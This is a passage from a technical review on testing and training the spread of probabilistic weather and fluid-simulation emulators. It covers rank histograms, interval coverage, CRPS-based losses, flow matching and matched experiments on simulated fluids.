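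Splitting the cases by situation reveals the mixture. If the low forecasts occur in winter, the high ones in summer and the overdispersed ones in between, separate histograms for each season show two opposite slopes and a dome. Bröcker and Kantz state the general rule that a reliable ensemble's ranks must be uniform within every group of situations as well as overall. They define a situation by the parameters of the underlying forecast distribution. These are usually unavailable, so evaluators have to use substitutes such as season, region or, for the smoke simulation, buoyancy.

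Splitting the forecasts the wrong way can mislead. If the evaluator in the example above groups them by spread, this separates the overdispersed third but leaves the forecasts centred too low and too high mixed together. Their joint histogram has 22.8% of the truths in each end bin and 17.7% in the middle, a U shape that suggests too little spread, even though the spread of these forecasts is exactly right. Adding spread would flatten the histogram without correcting the centring. Hamill also warned that biases which vary with the situation can produce a U shape.

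Grouping by the ensemble mean is also misleading when there are few members, because the group with the highest means includes cases in which the members came out high by chance. The truth tends to rank low in those cases, so that group's histogram slopes even if the forecasts are perfect. Grouping by information that existed before the network generated the members avoids this.

The choice of test cases can greatly change the measured spread-skill ratio. Lemaire and colleagues' diffusion model had an average ratio of 1.26 on randomly chosen test areas but 0.94 on a test set that favoured areas where heavy rain fell. The model may well have too much spread on ordinary days and slightly too little on wet ones, but selecting cases by their outcome also makes errors look larger, as the previous section explained. Splitting the random test set by the rainfall in the coarse ERA5 input would be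 a fairer check.

### Testing whether a histogram is flat

Even a perfect ensemble produces bars of unequal height. The standard check is Pearson's chi-square test. For *N* forecasts and *K* bins, with *N*<sub>k</sub> forecasts in bin *k*, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(N_k-N/K)^2}{N/K}$$

If 100 forecasts fall into five bins as 28, 18, 15, 17 and 22, the chi-squared statistic is 5.3. A perfect ensemble would produce a value at least that large 26% of the time, so the unevenness is not evidence of a fault.

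This calculation assumes that the 100 ranks are independent. Suppose the evaluator adds nine neighbouring grid cells to each forecast, and the truth has the same rank in all ten. The bars keep their proportions, but the statistic becomes 53 and the probability falls to about one in ten billion, although the extra cells contain no new information. Ranks in real neighbouring cells are often similar, though not always identical.

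The ranks of successive forecasts can also be dependent. *Assessing the Reliability of Ensemble Forecasting Systems under Serial Dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) shows that if the lead time is *L* steps and a forecast starts at every step, the ranks of a reliable ensemble are independent once the forecasts are at least *L* steps apart. For example, two ten-day forecasts issued a day apart share nine days of weather. If those nine days turn out warmer than expected, the truth will tend to rank high in both. One-day forecasts issued daily don't overlap, and a reliable ensemble already uses everything that happened before it started, so their ranks are independent even when the weather itself persists.

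Bröcker uses this to correct the test. The evaluator first chooses a pattern to look for and gives each bin a weight *w*, such that the weights sum to zero and their squares sum to one. For a slope across five bins, the weights are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, all divided by √10. For a U shape, they are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, divided by √14. Each forecast *t* then contributes *Z*<sub>t</sub>, which is √*K* times the weight of the bin containing the truth. The strength of the pattern and its estimated variance are

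$$d=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}Z_t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(d)\approx 1+\frac{2}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-l}Z_tZ_{t+l}$$

If the ranks were independent, the variance would be 1. The extra term accounts for the dependence between overlapping forecasts, and the sum can stop at *L* − 1 because the dependence ends there. The evaluator compares *d*² divided by the variance of *d* with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. To test several patterns together, the evaluator replaces the variance with a covariance matrix.

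The correction can reverse a test's result. Bröcker simulated a series in which each value was 0.95 times the previous one plus random noise, and made 100 forecasts ten steps ahead with seven members that were reliable by construction. The ordinary chi-square test wrongly rejected reliability, with a p-value of 0.0019, while the corrected test gave 0.72. In 1,000 repetitions with 400 forecasts each, the corrected test's p-values followed a uniform distribution, as they should for a valid test. The correction made less difference for 300 forecasts of a simulated two-dimensional fluid at the longest of three lead times, where a test for a slope gave a p-value of 0.33 with it and 0.27 without it. An evaluator can't know in advance how much the correction will matter for a new emulator.

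### Resampling whole trajectories or dates

Bröcker's test handles dependence in time but not between grid cells. For a whole map or simulation, the simplest approach is to treat each independent run as one case. For the smoke emulator, the evaluator randomly draws 20 trajectories with replacement from the 20 in the test set, keeping all the grid cells and frames of each trajectory together. Recalculating the histogram from each of a thousand such samples shows how much the bars would vary with a different test set.

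Weather has no separate trajectories, so the evaluator draws blocks of consecutive start dates instead, keeping the whole globe together for each date. The blocks should be longer than the lead time and long enough for the weather pattern to change. A year of forecasts contains only about twelve 30-day blocks, so even this uncertainty estimate will be rough.

Greenbury and colleagues follow the same principle without resampling. They calculate a statistic separately for each trajectory and divide its standard deviation across trajectories by the square root of the number of trajectories. Suppose the fraction of true values inside an interval has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across 20 trajectories. The standard error of the average is then 0.9 points. Treating the 4,096 cells of a single frame from each trajectory as independent would give about 0.1 points. Neither figure includes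 the variation from retraining the network.

### How many bins to use

The number of bins affects how uneven a histogram looks. The default is one bin per rank, but with few cases this produces a jagged picture that is easy to mistake for a fault. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, gives a way to use any number of bins. Each rank *r* becomes a number between 0 and 1,

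$$\tilde r=\frac{r-1+U}{n+1}$$

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1. A ten-member ensemble has 11 ranks, which can't be divided evenly into five groups, but the transformed values can. The same method allows a fair visual comparison between ensembles of different sizes.

To study how people judge rank histograms, Heinrich had more than 15 fellow statisticians at the Norwegian Computing Center label 432 of them as flat or not. A simple limit on the distance from flatness reproduced about four-fifths of their decisions. By that limit, a perfect ensemble with 100 independent cases would look unreliable about a third of the time with nine bins and about 5% of the time with five. With 50 cases, it would look unreliable about a third of the time even with five bins. Heinrich advises using no more than about ten bins, and never only two, which can't show whether the spread is right. Formal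 tests should use the original ranks, because merging them into bins discards information.

If an emulator is tested on 20 trajectories, the number of independent cases is closer to 20 than to the number of grid cells. The histogram may look smooth because it includes so many cells, but its shape can still be wrong.

### Interval coverage

Machine-learning researchers more often test prediction intervals. A central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile of the ensemble to the 95% quantile, and should contain the truth in 90% of cases. For interval limits *l* and *u* and truth *y*, over *N* test cases with *R* output values each,

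$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{NR}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf 1\{l_{jr}\le y_{jr}\le u_{jr}\}$$

where **1** equals one if the truth is inside the interval and zero otherwise. The output values include every grid cell, variable and predicted frame. A reliability curve plots the coverage against the promised, or nominal, level. Greenbury and colleagues use levels from 5% to 95%. A perfect curve follows the diagonal, and a curve below it shows that the intervals contain the truth too rarely.

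The mean coverage error is the average absolute difference between the coverage curve and the nominal level. If intervals of 50%, 80% and 90% contain the truth in 40%, 70% and 84% of cases, the differences are 10, 10 and 6 percentage points and the mean error is 8.7. An ensemble with too much spread could have the same mean error, so the curve is still needed to distinguish too much spread from too little. Chance variation keeps the mean error above zero even for a perfect ensemble, because absolute differences can't cancel.

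Coverage is a simplified rank histogram. It counts a truth above the interval's upper limit the same as one below its lower limit, so all the misses could be on one side without changing the result. Low coverage in some cases can also offset high coverage in others, and the histogram has the same problem. In the mixture of biased and overdispersed forecasts, the central 60% interval contains the truth in 60.4% of all cases, but in only 54.4% of the biased ones and 72.6% of the overdispersed ones.

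Wide intervals can also achieve the right coverage without being useful. An interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile of past July temperatures contains about 90% of July temperatures, but it is the same every day. The Winkler interval score penalises both width and misses:

$$W_\alpha=\text{width}+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(0,\;l-y,\;y-u)$$

The interval score is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the truth misses the interval, which is zero if the truth falls inside. Here α is the fraction of misses that the interval allows, or 0.1 for a 90% interval, and lower scores are better. A 90% interval from 10 to 16 °C scores 6 if the truth is 14 °C and 6 + 20 × 1 = 26 if the truth is 17 °C. An interval from 8 to 18 °C scores 10 in both cases. If the narrow intervals miss by 1 °C once in ten forecasts, they average 8, which is better than wide intervals that never miss. If they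 miss by 1 °C once in four forecasts, they average 11, which is worse.

The true quantiles give the best expected Winkler score, so a forecaster can't gain by widening or narrowing them. Greenbury and colleagues saw coverage worsen in some training runs while the validation loss was still improving, and they used the Winkler score, averaged over several levels, to choose which version of the network to keep. But the score also rewards accuracy, so a sharp emulator with poor coverage can beat a well-calibrated but less accurate one.

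### Why small ensembles undercover even when perfect

The ends of an interval are estimated from a limited number of members, and common ways of estimating them make the interval too narrow. With a perfect ensemble of ten members, the truth falls below the lowest member (rank 1) or above the highest (rank 11) in 2 out of 11 cases, so the full range of the members contains it only 82% of the time. An interval within that range can't reach 90% coverage unless the ensemble has at least 19 members.

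Many programs, including NumPy by default, treat the lowest member as the 0% quantile and the highest as the 100% quantile, and interpolate linearly between neighbouring members. Under this rule, the quantile at level *p* is at position 1 + (*n* − 1)*p* in the sorted ensemble. If the data are uniform between 0 and 1, the member at position *k* has an expected value of *k*/(*n* + 1), so the expected quantile is

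$$\mathbb E[q_p]=\frac{1+(n-1)p}{n+1}$$

For uniform data, the probability that the truth falls inside an interval equals the interval's width. The expected width of a nominal 90% interval is the difference between the quantiles at 0.95 and 0.05, so

$$\text{coverage}=0.9\times\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The same factor applies at every nominal level:

| Members | Nominal 50% interval | Nominal 90% interval | Whole ensemble range |
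|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 74% | 82% |
| 25 | 46% | 83% | 92% |
| 51 | 48% | 87% | 96% |

These figures are calculated for a perfect ensemble, not measured on any emulator. For bell-shaped data, the nominal 90% interval has slightly higher coverage but still falls short of 90%. Across levels from 5% to 95%, the mean coverage error of a perfect ensemble with *n* members is 1/(*n* + 1), or about 9 percentage points for ten members. An ensemble with too much spread could offset the narrow intervals and appear perfectly calibrated.

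Undercoverage can come from the number of ensemble members and the way a study calculates quantiles, so a reader should check both before blaming the model. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using intervals whose endpoints are ensemble members. For a perfect ensemble of *n* members, the interval from the *k*-th lowest member to the *k*-th highest contains the truth with probability (*n* + 1 − 2*k*)/(*n* + 1) for any continuous distribution. With ten members, the evaluator should compare coverage with 82%, 64% and 45% for *k* = 1, 2 and 3, instead of with round numbers.

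### Errors in the reference

Observation errors make the recorded values fall too often near the ends of the histogram. Suppose a very large ensemble is perfectly calibrated and has a spread of 1 °C, while the thermometer has an independent error of 0.5 °C. The nominal 90% interval then contains only 86% of the observations. If the thermometer's error is also 1 °C, coverage falls to 76%. The problem is worst at short lead times, when the ensemble spread is small.

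Hamill advises accounting for observation errors before interpreting the histogram. One way is to add a separate random draw from the observation-error distribution to each member before ranking. The members then vary for the same reasons as the observation, so a perfect ensemble produces a flat histogram again. But if the evaluator assumes too large an observation error, the added noise can hide a lack of spread. A reference that shares the forecast's errors can also hide it. Tests on simulated fluids don't need this adjustment.

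### Testing many places together

A rank histogram for a single grid cell doesn't show whether the ensemble has the right correlations between cells. Suppose rainfall at each of two places has the same distribution in the forecasts as in reality, with a standard deviation of 1. In reality the two places always get the same rainfall, but in the ensemble their rainfall varies independently. Both single-place histograms will be flat, but the average over the two places has a standard deviation of 1 in reality and only 0.71 in the ensemble. With 100 such places, the ensemble's standard deviation would be 0.1, and a forecast of the total flow into a river would be far too narrow. Pooling the ranks from all the cells into one histogram doesn't reveal the problem, because each rank still comes from a single cell.

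The most direct check is an ordinary rank histogram of a quantity that combines many cells, such as regional rainfall or the total kinetic energy of a fluid. Hamill warned that histograms for combinations of variables may not be flat even when the histograms for single variables are.

A more general method is the average-rank histogram. At each grid cell, the evaluator ranks the truth and all the members together. The evaluator then averages each field's ranks over all the cells and finds where the truth's average falls among the members' averages. Suppose there are three members and two cells. The truth is the highest of the four fields at both cells, so its average rank is 4. The members have ranks of 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1, so each averages 2. The truth therefore goes into the top bin. If the true values at different cells vary together and the members' values don't, the truth will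 often have the highest or lowest average, and the histogram over many cases will be U-shaped.

If the truth and the member fields are exchangeable, this histogram is flat too, because the procedure treats them all alike. But a U shape can come from either too little spread at each cell or cells within each member varying too independently of one another, so the histogram is easiest to interpret after the single-cell tests.

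### A procedure for testing an emulator

1. Fix the reference, the number of members and the quantile rule, and calculate what a perfect ensemble of that size would score. Add observation error to the members where necessary. This rules out faults that belong to the measurement rather than the emulator.
2. Choose the independent unit, such as a trajectory or a block of dates, and use it for every uncertainty estimate. Otherwise, thousands of related grid cells can turn chance variation into an apparent fault.
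3. At each lead time, map the mean bias and compare spread with error. This finds constant biases and gross errors in spread.
4. Plot rank histograms for each variable, breaking ties at random, and test them for a slope and a U shape. These can reveal lopsided forecasts and badly shaped tails that the variance misses.
5. Repeat the spread and rank tests within groups of cases chosen by information available before the forecast. Opposite faults in different situations can then no longer cancel between groups.
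6. Measure coverage for intervals that end on members, and compare Winkler scores with those of a simple reference such as the historical range. An emulator can't pass both with intervals that are merely wide.
7. Test regional totals and average ranks. Members that are right at every cell but wrong as whole fields will fail here.

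## How the training loss sets the spread

Comparing an ensemble with past outcomes shows whether its spread is wrong, but not why. The cause is often the loss, the quantity the model is trained to minimise. Some losses don't reward spread at all, and others reward the right amount only under conditions that real training may not meet.

### Why squared error gives one blurred forecast

Suppose a developer adds random noise to a network but trains it on squared error. For a given input, let the truth *y* have mean μ and variance σ², and let the members have mean *m* and variance *s*². The expected loss for a member *x* is

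$$\mathbb E\big[(x-y)^2\big]=\sigma^2+(m-\mu)^2+s^2$$

The network can't change σ². The other terms are smallest when *m* = μ and *s* = 0, so the network learns to ignore the noise and output the average of the possible outcomes.

For a whole field, that average is blurred. Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall in one of two valleys, with equal chances. A forecast of 10 mm in one valley and none in the other is either perfect or wrong by 10 mm in both, so its squared errors add up to 100 on average. A forecast of 5 mm in each valley always totals 50. Squared error therefore favours the 5 mm forecast, even though that outcome never happens. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced shower is penalised once where it fell and again where it was forecast. Absolute error doesn't reward spread either, but it leads to the median instead of the mean.

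Training several networks this way doesn't add the missing spread, because they all approximate the same average. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), which describes the method behind AIFS ENS, notes that the first machine-learned weather ensembles were mostly built this way and tended to have too little spread.

### The CRPS

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the truth is known. With lower scores better, the rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the distribution the truth really comes from. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is strictly proper for a single quantity. For *M* members it is

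$$\text{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j-x_k|$$

The first term is the average distance from the members to the truth. The second subtracts half the average difference between members, so it lowers the loss more when the members are further apart.

Suppose three members forecast 12, 15 and 21 °C and the truth is 18 °C. The distances to the truth are 6, 3 and 3, which average 4. The differences between members are 3, 9 and 6. The double sum counts each difference twice, which gives 36, and dividing by 2 × 3² gives 2. The CRPS is therefore 4 − 2 = 2 °C. Three identical members at the ensemble mean, 16 °C, would also score 2 °C, so the spread did not improve the score here.

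### How a small training ensemble shrinks the spread

The double sum includes each member's difference from itself, which is always zero. These zeros reduce the reward for disagreement, especially when there are few members. The fair CRPS leaves them out by dividing by 2*M*(*M* − 1) instead of 2*M*². In the example, the second term becomes 36/12 = 3 and the score falls to 1, half the score of the three identical members.

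A short calculation shows how much this matters in training. Let the truth be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the network draw its members independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The average absolute value of a zero-mean normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. A member and the truth differ by a variable with standard deviation √(1 + *s*²), and two members by one with standard deviation √2 *s*. The expected plain CRPS is therefore

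$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\left[\sqrt{1+s^2}-\frac{M-1}{M}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives

$$s^2=\frac{(M-1)^2}{M^2+2M-1}$$

With two members, *s*² is 1/7, so the best standard deviation is 0.38, although the true value is 1. The fair version removes the factor (*M* − 1)/*M*, which makes the best value 1 for any number of members. The table also includes the almost-fair CRPS, a compromise explained below.

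| Training ensemble size | Plain CRPS | Almost-fair CRPS | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1 |

Generating more members after training doesn't repair this shrinkage, because the network has already learned to draw them from too narrow a distribution.

### The weakness of the fair CRPS

With two members, the fair CRPS is zero whenever the truth lies between them, however far apart they are. Otherwise it is the distance from the truth to the nearer member. The spread doesn't grow without limit because the members are independent random draws, so the network can't ensure that they fall on opposite sides of the truth. Widely scattered members often land on the same side and far from the truth, which makes the loss large.

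Trouble arises when one of the two members equals the truth exactly. The other can then take any value without changing the score. The same happens in a larger ensemble if all the members but one equal the truth. Lang, Alexe and colleagues point out that exact matches become more likely when training uses low-precision numbers, as it commonly does to save time and memory. They propose mixing the two versions, with a weight α on the fair one:

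$$\text{afCRPS}_\alpha=\frac1M\sum_j|x_j-y|-\frac{1-\epsilon}{2M(M-1)}\sum_j\sum_k|x_j-x_k|,\qquad \epsilon=\frac{1-\alpha}{M}$$

They use α = 0.95. With two members, ε is 0.025, and a stray member adds 0.0125 to the loss for every unit of distance from the truth. This penalty is small but no longer zero, and it lowers the standard deviation that minimizes the loss in the normal example by only 5%.

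To deal with the problem, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (*FourCastNet 3*, 2025) changed the loss while training NVIDIA's weather emulator of the same name. They found that the fair CRPS was occasionally unstable early in training, so they began with the plain CRPS and 16 members, which would give a standard deviation of 0.89 in the normal example. They then switched to the fair CRPS with two members and later four.

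In the last stage of their training, the draws are not independent, because every second member uses the previous member's noise with the sign reversed. Bonev and colleagues found that this improved performance. But if the members responded linearly to the noise, each pair would always fall on opposite sides of the centre, and with four members the expected fair CRPS would be lowest at a standard deviation of 1.36 instead of 1. Real networks aren't linear and the stage was short, so the effect may be much smaller. Still, whether the score is fair depends on how the members are drawn.

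### What a proper score does not promise

A proper score is best when the forecast matches the true distribution, on average over the distribution that supplies the training cases. A network that can't represent the true distribution may score best with the wrong spread. For example, suppose a network can only produce a normal distribution with the same spread every day, and it forecasts the earlier mix of settled and unsettled days, with typical errors of 1 and 3 °C. Its fair CRPS would be lowest at a spread of 1.88 °C, but its root-mean-square error would be 2.24 °C, so its spread-skill ratio would be 0.84 even after perfect training.

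Moderate errors in spread also change the score little. In the standard normal example, a spread 20% too small raises the expected fair CRPS by 1.1%. A network that cut its errors by 2% while its spread became 20% too small would therefore improve its score. This may help explain why Greenbury and colleagues saw coverage worsen while the validation loss was still falling. They suggest that training had drifted towards minimising absolute error, which does not reward spread.

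Rollouts also take the network outside its training conditions. Lang, Alexe and colleagues trained on rollouts of up to 12 steps (72 hours), but a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Because the training loss never includes day 10, it can't guarantee the correct spread on that day.

### Scoring cells one at a time

Most emulators trained with the CRPS apply it separately to each variable at each grid cell and average the results. This score, like a single-cell rank histogram, ignores how the cells vary together. Bonev and colleagues illustrate this by shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble independently at each location. The fields become physically implausible, but the score doesn't change.

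Even smooth, coherent fields can have errors that a pointwise score does not detect. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) showed this in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score*, using sine waves of equal height, each shifted sideways by a random amount. The values at any one point have the same distribution whatever the wavelength, so the pointwise fair CRPS was the same for right and wrong wavelengths. A loss that split the waves into three ranges of scale and scored each range separately identified the right wavelength.

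The energy score is a more direct remedy. It has the same form as the CRPS, but replaces the absolute difference between two numbers with the distance between two whole fields:

$$\text{ES}=\frac1M\sum_j\lVert x_j-y\rVert-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_j\sum_k\lVert x_j-x_k\rVert$$

The energy score measures the distance between two fields as the square root of the sum of squared differences over all grid cells. It is strictly proper for the whole field, and dividing by 2*M*(*M* − 1) makes it fair, as with the CRPS. But large-scale differences dominate the distance. If fine detail accounts for 1% of the squared difference between two fields, removing all of it changes the distance by only 0.5%.

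Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring*, trained versions of AIFS-CRPS on a grid of about one degree with several losses. The energy score for the whole globe controlled small-scale variability no better than the pointwise CRPS and gave somewhat worse forecasts in the tropics. Scoring each grid point together with its 16 nearest neighbours gave the best forecasts in the tropics. *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), which describes an ocean and sea-ice emulator, uses patches of three by three cells for similar reasons. Because a local score does not measure links between distant places, Lang and colleagues added the global energy score with a weight of 0.1, which makes the combined loss strictly proper again.

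Other developers score the waves that make up a field. FourCastNet 3 adds a CRPS term for each coefficient of the field's spherical harmonics, the globe's equivalent of sine waves. *HiRO-ACE* (2025), on emulating a global storm-resolving model, applies the energy score to each coefficient, treated as a pair of numbers. It suggests that this extra term would make the fully fair CRPS safe to use, because when one member predicts a point perfectly, the other would still be constrained. The operational AIFS ENS uses the multi-scale loss from the sine-wave study.

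In the 2025 tests, the multi-scale loss left forecast skill unchanged but made small-scale variability more realistic. The 2026 spectral experiments compared twelve losses and found that the weight given to each scale and variable mattered at least as much as the choice of score, although the networks were small and trained briefly. Both studies judged the losses by forecast scores and by the amount of variability at each scale, neither of which measures whether the spread of a regional total matches its error.

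### One noise vector for the whole field

FGN instead keeps the pointwise fair CRPS and restricts how the members can differ. At each step, each network has only 32 shared random numbers with which to vary an output of 87 million values, far too few to vary neighbouring cells independently. Alet and colleagues suggest that, under this constraint, the easiest way to get the distribution right at every cell is to learn how the cells vary together.

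They present this as speculation, but they also tested a version of FGN with one smaller network and no rollout training, so its loss contained only single-cell scores. It still beat GenCast on almost every measure, including those for combinations of cells. A suitable network trained with a pointwise loss can therefore produce good joint forecasts.

But the constraint doesn't guarantee them. In the sine-wave example, a single random number, the sideways shift, generates a coherent wave of the wrong length. The number of noise inputs limits how many patterns the ensemble can contain, but the pointwise loss doesn't determine which ones. FGN also produced faint honeycomb patterns in some fields, which Alet and colleagues think may have come from too tight a constraint. Slightly more than 32 random numbers might work better.

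### What diffusion and flow matching optimise

Diffusion and flow matching involve no comparison between members during training. For flow matching, with *x*<sub>t</sub> as the mixture of noise *z* and truth *y* at point *t* on the path between them, the loss is

$$\mathbb E\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,x_{\text{in}})-(y-z)\big\rVert^2$$

where *v*<sub>θ</sub> is the network's output and *x*<sub>in</sub> the current state. Diffusion networks minimise a similar loss.

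Both losses are squared errors, but they don't eliminate spread because the network learns an average direction over only the outcomes compatible with the mixture it receives. Near *t* = 0 this average covers nearly all possible outcomes, and near *t* = 1 only a few. Following the exact average directions in infinitely small steps turns the noise distribution into the correct distribution of whole fields. In theory, this removes both the shrinkage from small training ensembles and the pointwise problem.

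In practice the number of steps is finite. For a normal distribution, the effect of simple equal steps, called Euler steps, can be calculated exactly. The table gives the resulting spread as a fraction of the correct one, assuming that the network has learned the directions perfectly and the starting noise has a standard deviation of 1:

| Correct spread | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
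| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

The solver needs more steps when the correct distribution is narrower, which is a problem for emulators that predict the next state very accurately. With too few steps, the spread is wrong but the mean is still exactly right, so checking the mean's accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this. In Greenbury and colleagues' tests, reducing the number of steps often worsened coverage but hardly changed the error of the ensemble mean, as this calculation suggests. Real networks also make mistakes in the directions they predict, which can add spread, so the table shows only a tendency, and a particular emulator may behave differently.

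*Improving Ensemble Filters with Flow Matching* (2026) updates ensembles with new observations using ten Euler steps, then corrects the remaining underdispersion by multiplying each member's distance from the ensemble mean by a single factor. It uses the factor between 0.80 and 2.00 that gives the lowest CRPS on held-out data.

Compression can also distort the spread. To save computation, many developers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses and reconstructs each field, and then run flow matching on the compressed, or latent, version. The loss then matches distributions in the latent space, while the usual tests measure spread and error on the original grid. Detail lost in compression adds to the error, but if all the members lack it, it adds nothing to the spread. This lowers the spread-skill ratio, as independent observation error does, but here the ensemble really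 is underdispersed.

Greenbury and colleagues found that flow matching with 50 steps had much better coverage on the full grid than in the latent space. For the smoke simulation, compressing the fields 24-fold instead of sixfold made coverage even worse. Compression therefore probably caused more of the missing spread than the number of steps did.

A diffusion ensemble can have too little spread even when such compression isn't the obvious cause. *HRRRCast* (2025) reported an average spread-error ratio of 0.6 for selected variables in a diffusion emulator for regional storms. It proposed perturbing the starting state and adding fresh noise during the denoising steps. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compared a later version with a separate network trained on an almost-fair CRPS with two members. The CRPS network's spread was substantially closer to its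 error, but the diffusion model's storms were sharper and more coherent. A developer may reasonably prefer sharper, more coherent storms to better calibration, so calibration alone doesn't determine which loss to use.

### Fitting the training data too closely

All these losses measure errors on training data, where a network is usually more accurate than on new cases. If the network learns a spread that matches its training errors, that spread will be too small on new cases.

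Ordinary regression shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model fits 20 coefficients to 100 observations whose noise has a variance of 1. The fit absorbs some of the noise, so the average squared error is 0.8 on the training data and 1.2 on new observations at the same inputs. A spread matched to the training errors gives a spread-to-error ratio on new observations of √(0.8/1.2), or about 0.82. A network that memorised its training data completely would have no training error, so it would learn a spread of zero.

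*Mind the Residual Gap* (2026) examines this problem in systems that add fine detail to coarse weather maps in two stages. One network predicts the average, and a second, trained on the first network's errors, generates random errors to add to it. If the first network has overfitted, its errors are smaller on the training data than on new data, so the second will produce too little spread even if it reproduces the training errors perfectly.

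One remedy is to set the spread using data that the main network hasn't fitted. *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates* (Brito, 2026) does this during training with two kinds of noise. The training data determine the network's weights and the level of the first kind, which covers the errors that remain in the fit. After every five training steps, a separate update uses held-out data to adjust only the second kind, which usually acts inside the network. This second noise grows if the network does worse on held-out cases than on training cases. It has few adjustable values, so it has little capacity to overfit the held-out data.

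Brito tested the method on one-dimensional simulations with 160 grid points, hiding part of each field from the network. The comparisons were dropout at a fixed rate of 10% and an ensemble of three separately trained networks. The table gives the mean coverage error in percentage points, over nominal levels from 10% to 90%:

| Share of the field observed | Dual noise | Dropout | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
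| 40% | 3.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 6.1 | 37.0 | 29.4 |

Dual noise also had the lowest coverage error in four more tests that varied the amount of training data, though the error was still 9.7 points with the smallest training set. It gave the true values the highest likelihood in only two of the eight settings. This likelihood depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

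The comparison favours dual noise, because Brito tuned neither the dropout rate nor the spread of the three networks on the held-out data. Rescaling their spread with the same data would have been a stronger test. Each held-out example may also require a slow simulation. In a separate demonstration on air pressure over car bodies, Brito used 30 examples for training and 50 to adjust the noise. All the results are for a single step from a true state, and Brito leaves calibration over long rollouts to future work.

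## Matched experiments on simulated fluids and other physical systems

Theory explains how a training loss, a compressed representation or a long rollout can distort the spread, but not how much each one matters. Simulated systems are useful for measuring this because the simulator's output is the exact truth, and a researcher can change one part of an emulator while keeping the rest fixed to see how that part affects calibration. However, the experiments in this section use small grids or idealised flows, and none uses real observations. They can show that compression harms an ensemble, for example, but not how well a high-resolution weather emulator is calibrated.

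### Two emulators with equal budgets

Greenbury and colleagues compared a noise-injected network, trained on the almost-fair CRPS, with a flow-matching network on four simulated systems, all on 64-by-64 grids. Two are the rising smoke and the stirred superfluid from earlier sections. The third is a pair of reacting chemicals (the Gray-Scott equations) that form six patterns, including spots, spirals and mazes. The fourth is a vortex that spins and slowly diffuses. It is the easiest to predict because every simulation starts from the same state and only two constants vary.

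Both networks are transformers with about 80 million parameters, each trained for 94 GPU-hours, and both predict four frames from one. The noise-injected network works on the full grid and was trained with ensembles of eight members. The flow-matching network works on fields that a separate autoencoder has compressed two- to sixfold. Both were evaluated with ensembles of ten members.

The match is close but not perfect. The autoencoder adds 49 million parameters, and its training was additional to the flow-matching budget. Other choices favoured the noise-injected network. Greenbury and colleagues chose which version of it to use with a score that rewards coverage, but used the last version of the flow-matching network. They also gave the noise-injected network constants such as the buoyancy as extra input fields, whereas the flow-matching network received them through the scaling factors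 inside its layers. When the noise-injected smoke network received its constants through the scaling factors too, its coverage got worse.

### Results after one step

The table gives results for a single four-frame prediction from a true state. Error is a percentage of the field's standard deviation, and coverage error is in percentage points.

| System | Training | Spread-skill ratio | Mean coverage error | Error (%) | Time per sample (ms) |
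|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex | CRPS | 1.07 | 4 | 0.018 | 15 |
| Vortex | Flow matching | 1.31 | 2 | 0.022 | 672 |
| Smoke | CRPS | 1.16 | 12 | 0.56 | 15 |
| Smoke | Flow matching | 0.65 | 28 | 0.87 | 715 |
| Chemicals | CRPS | 0.67 | 20 | 0.11 | 14 |
| Chemicals | Flow matching | 0.57 | 18 | 0.13 | 687 |
| Superfluid | CRPS | 0.92 | 4 | 2.8 | 15 |
| Superfluid | Flow matching | 0.44 | 24 | 3.2 | 647 |

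Greenbury and colleagues give no formula for their ratio. If they didn't correct it for the ensemble having only ten members, every value should be about 5% higher, which would not change the pattern.

The CRPS network's ratio is closer to 1 than the flow-matching network's on all four systems, and its coverage is much better on the smoke and the superfluid. On the chemicals, both networks have far too little spread. Their coverage errors there differ by 1.5 points before rounding, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.6, so the difference could easily be chance. On the superfluid, the two ensembles are almost equally accurate, but flow matching has less than half the spread that would match its error.

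The CRPS network is also more than 40 times faster to sample, but it is slower to train. Each pass over the training data took 175 to 213 seconds, compared with 24 to 29 seconds for flow matching, so flow matching made about seven times as many passes within the same budget.

### Forecasts of 100 frames

Coverage usually gets worse as the rollout continues. For the smoke, the CRPS ensemble's nominal 90% interval contained the truth in 73% of cases at the first frame and 37% at the last, while flow matching's coverage fell from 60% to 19%. Averaged over all 100 frames, the CRPS ensemble's coverage ranged from 87% on the vortex to 43% on the chemicals, and flow matching's ranged from 65% to 34%. Nominal 10% intervals stayed within 9 points of their target, but this is weak evidence of good calibration, since their coverage can't fall short by more than 10 points.

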